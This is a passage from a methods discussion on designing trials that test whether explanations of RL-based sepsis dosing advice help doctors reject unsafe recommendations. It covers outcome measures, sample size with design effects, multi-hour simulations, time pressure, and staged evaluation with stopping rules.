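The primary outcome is the panel's rating of each doctor's final choice. Sivaraman and colleagues used five specialists with 15 to 22 years of intensive care experience for their 2026 experiment, and a new panel could use the same seven-point scale. The researchers should decide before the trial which ratings count as harmful or acceptable. They should report harmful choices after unsafe advice separately from acceptable choices after safe advice, and check what each doctor had chosen before seeing the advice.

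Researchers who also calculate the weight of advice should keep negative values. Rosbach and colleagues note that others often change these to zero. Suppose a doctor plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 400 ml, and cuts the dose to 80 ml. The weight is (80 − 100) ÷ (400 − 100) = −0.07. Recording it as zero would hide that the doctor moved away from the advice.

### Reading the results together

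The table suggests how to interpret the results for an explanation compared with no explanation.

| Load | Confidence | After safe advice | After unsafe advice | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Higher | Same or better | Worse | False reassurance. Reject the explanation. |
| Higher | Lower in harmful choices | Same | Better | Useful checking, possibly worth the effort. |
| Lower | Higher in good choices, lower in harmful ones | Same or better | Better | The best result. Test it in harder conditions. |
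| Higher | Lower throughout | Worse | Better | General distrust. Doctors reject good advice too. |
| Lower | Higher throughout | Same | Same | Easier to use, but the added confidence is unjustified. |
| Higher | Same | Same | Same | Wasted effort. Simplify or remove the explanation. |

Combining the results for safe and unsafe advice could hide false reassurance whenever most of the advice was safe.

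Reporting results separately for correct and wrong advice can also mislead, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment that did not involve RL, illustrates. Explanations increased how often people followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007). When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. These two effects did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.387), so the results don't show that explanations helped people follow good advice without making them follow more bad advice. The explanations may have made people slightly more willing to follow any advice. Sepsis researchers should test directly whether the two effects differ.

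Whether an explanation is worth the extra effort depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose an explanation adds 20 seconds to each decision and helps doctors avoid 10 more of every 100 unsafe doses. If 10 in 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, doctors would spend about five and a half extra hours to avoid one unsafe dose. That seems worthwhile if the dose could kill someone. If only one in 1,000 is unsafe, avoiding one unsafe dose would take about 56 hours, and the hospital might do better to show the explanation only when a dose is unusual for that patient.

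### How many doctors?

Decisions by the same doctor tend to resemble one another. A doctor who is cautious with fluid for one patient will probably be cautious with the next, so six decisions by one doctor are less informative than one decision by each of six doctors. The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses this as the share of the total variation in decisions that comes from differences between doctors. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

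design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of decisions per doctor. With six cases per doctor and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. If 40 doctors make 240 decisions, those decisions carry only as much information about the explanations as 120 independent ones.

Most ICCs fall between 0 and 0.2, but Sivaraman and colleagues allowed for values up to 0.4 when they planned their sepsis experiment. At 0.4, the 240 decisions would provide only as much information as 80 independent ones. Each extra case per doctor adds less information than the one before. With an ICC of 0.2, six cases from one doctor count as three independent decisions, 12 cases count as 3.75, and the total never exceeds five, however many cases the doctor sees.

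This loss occurs because each doctor sees only one type of explanation. Every doctor sees both safe and unsafe advice, so similarity between a doctor's decisions makes the comparison of the two more precise. A cautious doctor is cautious with both, and the caution cancels out. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, show this for patients grouped by hospital, and the same mathematics applies to decisions grouped by doctor. If every doctor sees the same proportion of safe and unsafe advice, the design effect on an outcome such as a rating is 1 − ICC, or 0.8, and the 240 decisions give as precise a comparison as 300 independent ones.

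The main question, whether a good explanation protects patients from unsafe advice, still requires a comparison between groups of doctors. Suppose doctors without an explanation make a harmful choice after 20% of unsafe recommendations, and the researchers hope a good explanation will halve this. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, they need

n = 7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)² ≈ 196

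independent decisions in each group. Each doctor sees two unsafe recommendations, so the design effect is 1.2 and the researchers need about 236 decisions from 118 doctors per group. Three groups would take 354 doctors, about half as many again as the 228 in Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment.

A team that can't recruit so many could drop the poor explanation and use 236 doctors, but it should keep the group without an explanation. Many teams recruit far fewer people. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed 41 purely quantitative studies, and 21 of them had 16 participants or fewer. They recommend that researchers who expect such small numbers do thorough interviews instead.

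The researchers should also draw each doctor's cases from a larger set of patients. In the analysis, they should allow for differences between cases as well as between doctors, as Sivaraman and colleagues did with their six cases.

### Following a patient for several hours

The trial described so far would suit almost any AI that recommends a dose. RL advice also needs testing over a sequence of decisions, since each dose affects the next recommendation.

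Small concessions can add up if, for example, a doctor plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 300 ml every hour, and each hour the doctor closes a quarter of the gap between the current dose and the AI's.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose (ml) | 150 | 188 | 216 | 237 | 253 | 264 |

The weight of advice is only 0.25 each hour, but over six hours the patient receives about 1,300 ml instead of the planned 600 ml. Nobody has shown that doctors drift like this, and many would stop when they saw the patient's breathing get worse. But an experiment with one decision per patient could not detect this drift.

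Sequences of treatment decisions also affect what an explanation means. A Q-value estimates the outcome of an action if every later action is the one the model rates best. If the display shows a 22% risk of death with more vasopressor, a doctor who accepts this dose but rejects the next three has no reason to expect that risk, even if the model is right. Researchers could ask doctors what later decisions they think the figure depends on. This would be a good clinical version of the tests that Gyevnar and Towers propose.

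With 25 dose combinations at each of six hourly decisions, there are about 244 million possible paths, too many to write out. Researchers could instead write five versions of the patient for each hour after the first, ranging from much worse to much better. The doctor's dose would determine which version came next. Six hours would then require only 26 patient descriptions, few enough for experts to check them all. The patient's course would not be fully realistic, but every doctor would face a consequence of the previous dose.

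In this version of the trial, doctors should rate their effort and confidence every hour, perhaps using the single-question effort scale to limit disruption to the exercise. Some doctors should receive an unsafe recommendation in the first hour and others in the fifth, after four sound ones. If effort ratings fall over the hours, doctors have probably learned to use the display if they still reject the late unsafe dose, but have probably stopped checking if they accept it.

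### Time pressure, seniority and repeated use

Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment shows why time pressure belongs in the trial. The experts estimated tumor cells in 20 images alone, then did so again at least two weeks later with the AI's help, with a time limit on half the images each time. The AI improved their performance overall. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert replaced a correct answer with a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. ("Correct" here meant on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test.)

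Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it seemed to make them larger, and the experts relied more on the AI when they had to hurry. Sepsis researchers should therefore measure both how often a final dose falls outside the acceptable range and how far outside it is. They could limit half the cases to about a minute each, since physicians in the 2026 sepsis experiment typically took 106 seconds.

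Pathologists who were more experienced or more confident when working alone relied less on the AI, but those who were more confident while using it relied on it more. A single average would hide this difference, which is another reason to record confidence both before and after the advice.

Random assignment should also balance seniority, so that each group has a similar mix of junior and senior doctors. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of experience. In the 82 studies, experience had no consistent effect on performance. Senior doctors did better in one study and residents in another, and in a third, using the explanations hurt the performance of the least experienced people most. Separate results would also give a hospital where trainees cover the night shift the information it needs about how trainees performed.

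Repeated use is harder to study. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues point out that reliance develops with repeated use, but most researchers test a prototype only once. In *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025) reviewed 62 studies of explainable AI and called for longer clinical studies. A modest start would be to invite some of the doctors back for three monthly sessions. The last should include new unsafe recommendations and several cases without AI, to check whether the doctors have become less careful or less skilled.

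### Starting with the cheapest test

Testing with written cases is fairly cheap, though a hospital trial would cost too much. Sivaraman and colleagues offered each physician $75, or about $17,000 for the 228 in their analysis, and collected the responses in just over seven weeks. Sessions in the new trial would be longer, so paying 354 doctors twice as much each would cost about $53,000, plus the cost of staff and the expert panel. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than cost, because the 228 came from lists of 1,691 physicians. With the same proportion taking part, the new trial would need a list of about 2,600.

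Researchers can also reuse the patient scenarios in the supplements to *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which include safe and unsafe versions of every scenario, with reasons for each.

The cheapest way to run the whole program is in stages, with a stopping rule for each. The limits below are suggestions, and researchers should set their own before they begin.

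| Stage | Main question | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Does the explanation change how doctors handle unsafe advice? | Harmful choices increase, or the results can't rule out an increase of 10 percentage points. |
| Simulation | Do doctors keep rejecting unsafe advice for several hours, under pressure and with interruptions? | They accept clearly more unsafe doses late in the session than early on. |
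| Shadow mode | How often is the advice unsafe for current patients? | The researchers can't show that the rate is below 1 in 100. |
| Bedside | Are doses and patient outcomes at least as good as without the system? | An independent safety board finds more harmful doses or worse outcomes than in a comparison group. |

The 10-point limit for written cases would be too loose for a hospital, but a trial of this size can't support a much stricter one. With 118 doctors per group, the margin of error would be about eight points either way if the two displays were equally safe. An explanation that only makes the system easier to use could pass this stage, but a developer who claims it protects patients should have to show that harmful choices became less common.

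A good result on paper may not hold in a busy room, so the next step is a simulation, which can also include the nurses who would adjust the doses.

Shadow mode can't test load or confidence, but it can show how often the system is wrong, which researchers need to know to judge whether an explanation is worth the effort it takes. Estimating this rate precisely takes many patients. If reviewers found nothing unsafe in 300 independent recommendations, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. But if the 300 came from 15 patients with 20 recommendations each, and the ICC was 0.2, the design effect would be 4.8. The recommendations would then provide only as much information as about 63 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise to nearly 5%. Any unsafe advice the reviewers found could be added to the written cases, so that doctors are tested on mistakes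 the system really makes.

At the bedside, researchers should start with a few patients, a senior doctor present and an easy way to turn the system off. They should record every recommendation, the dose the patient received and the reason for any difference. They should ask clinicians to rate their effort and confidence only when the patient is stable. If this small study finds no sign of harm, the next step is a randomized trial with thousands of patients.
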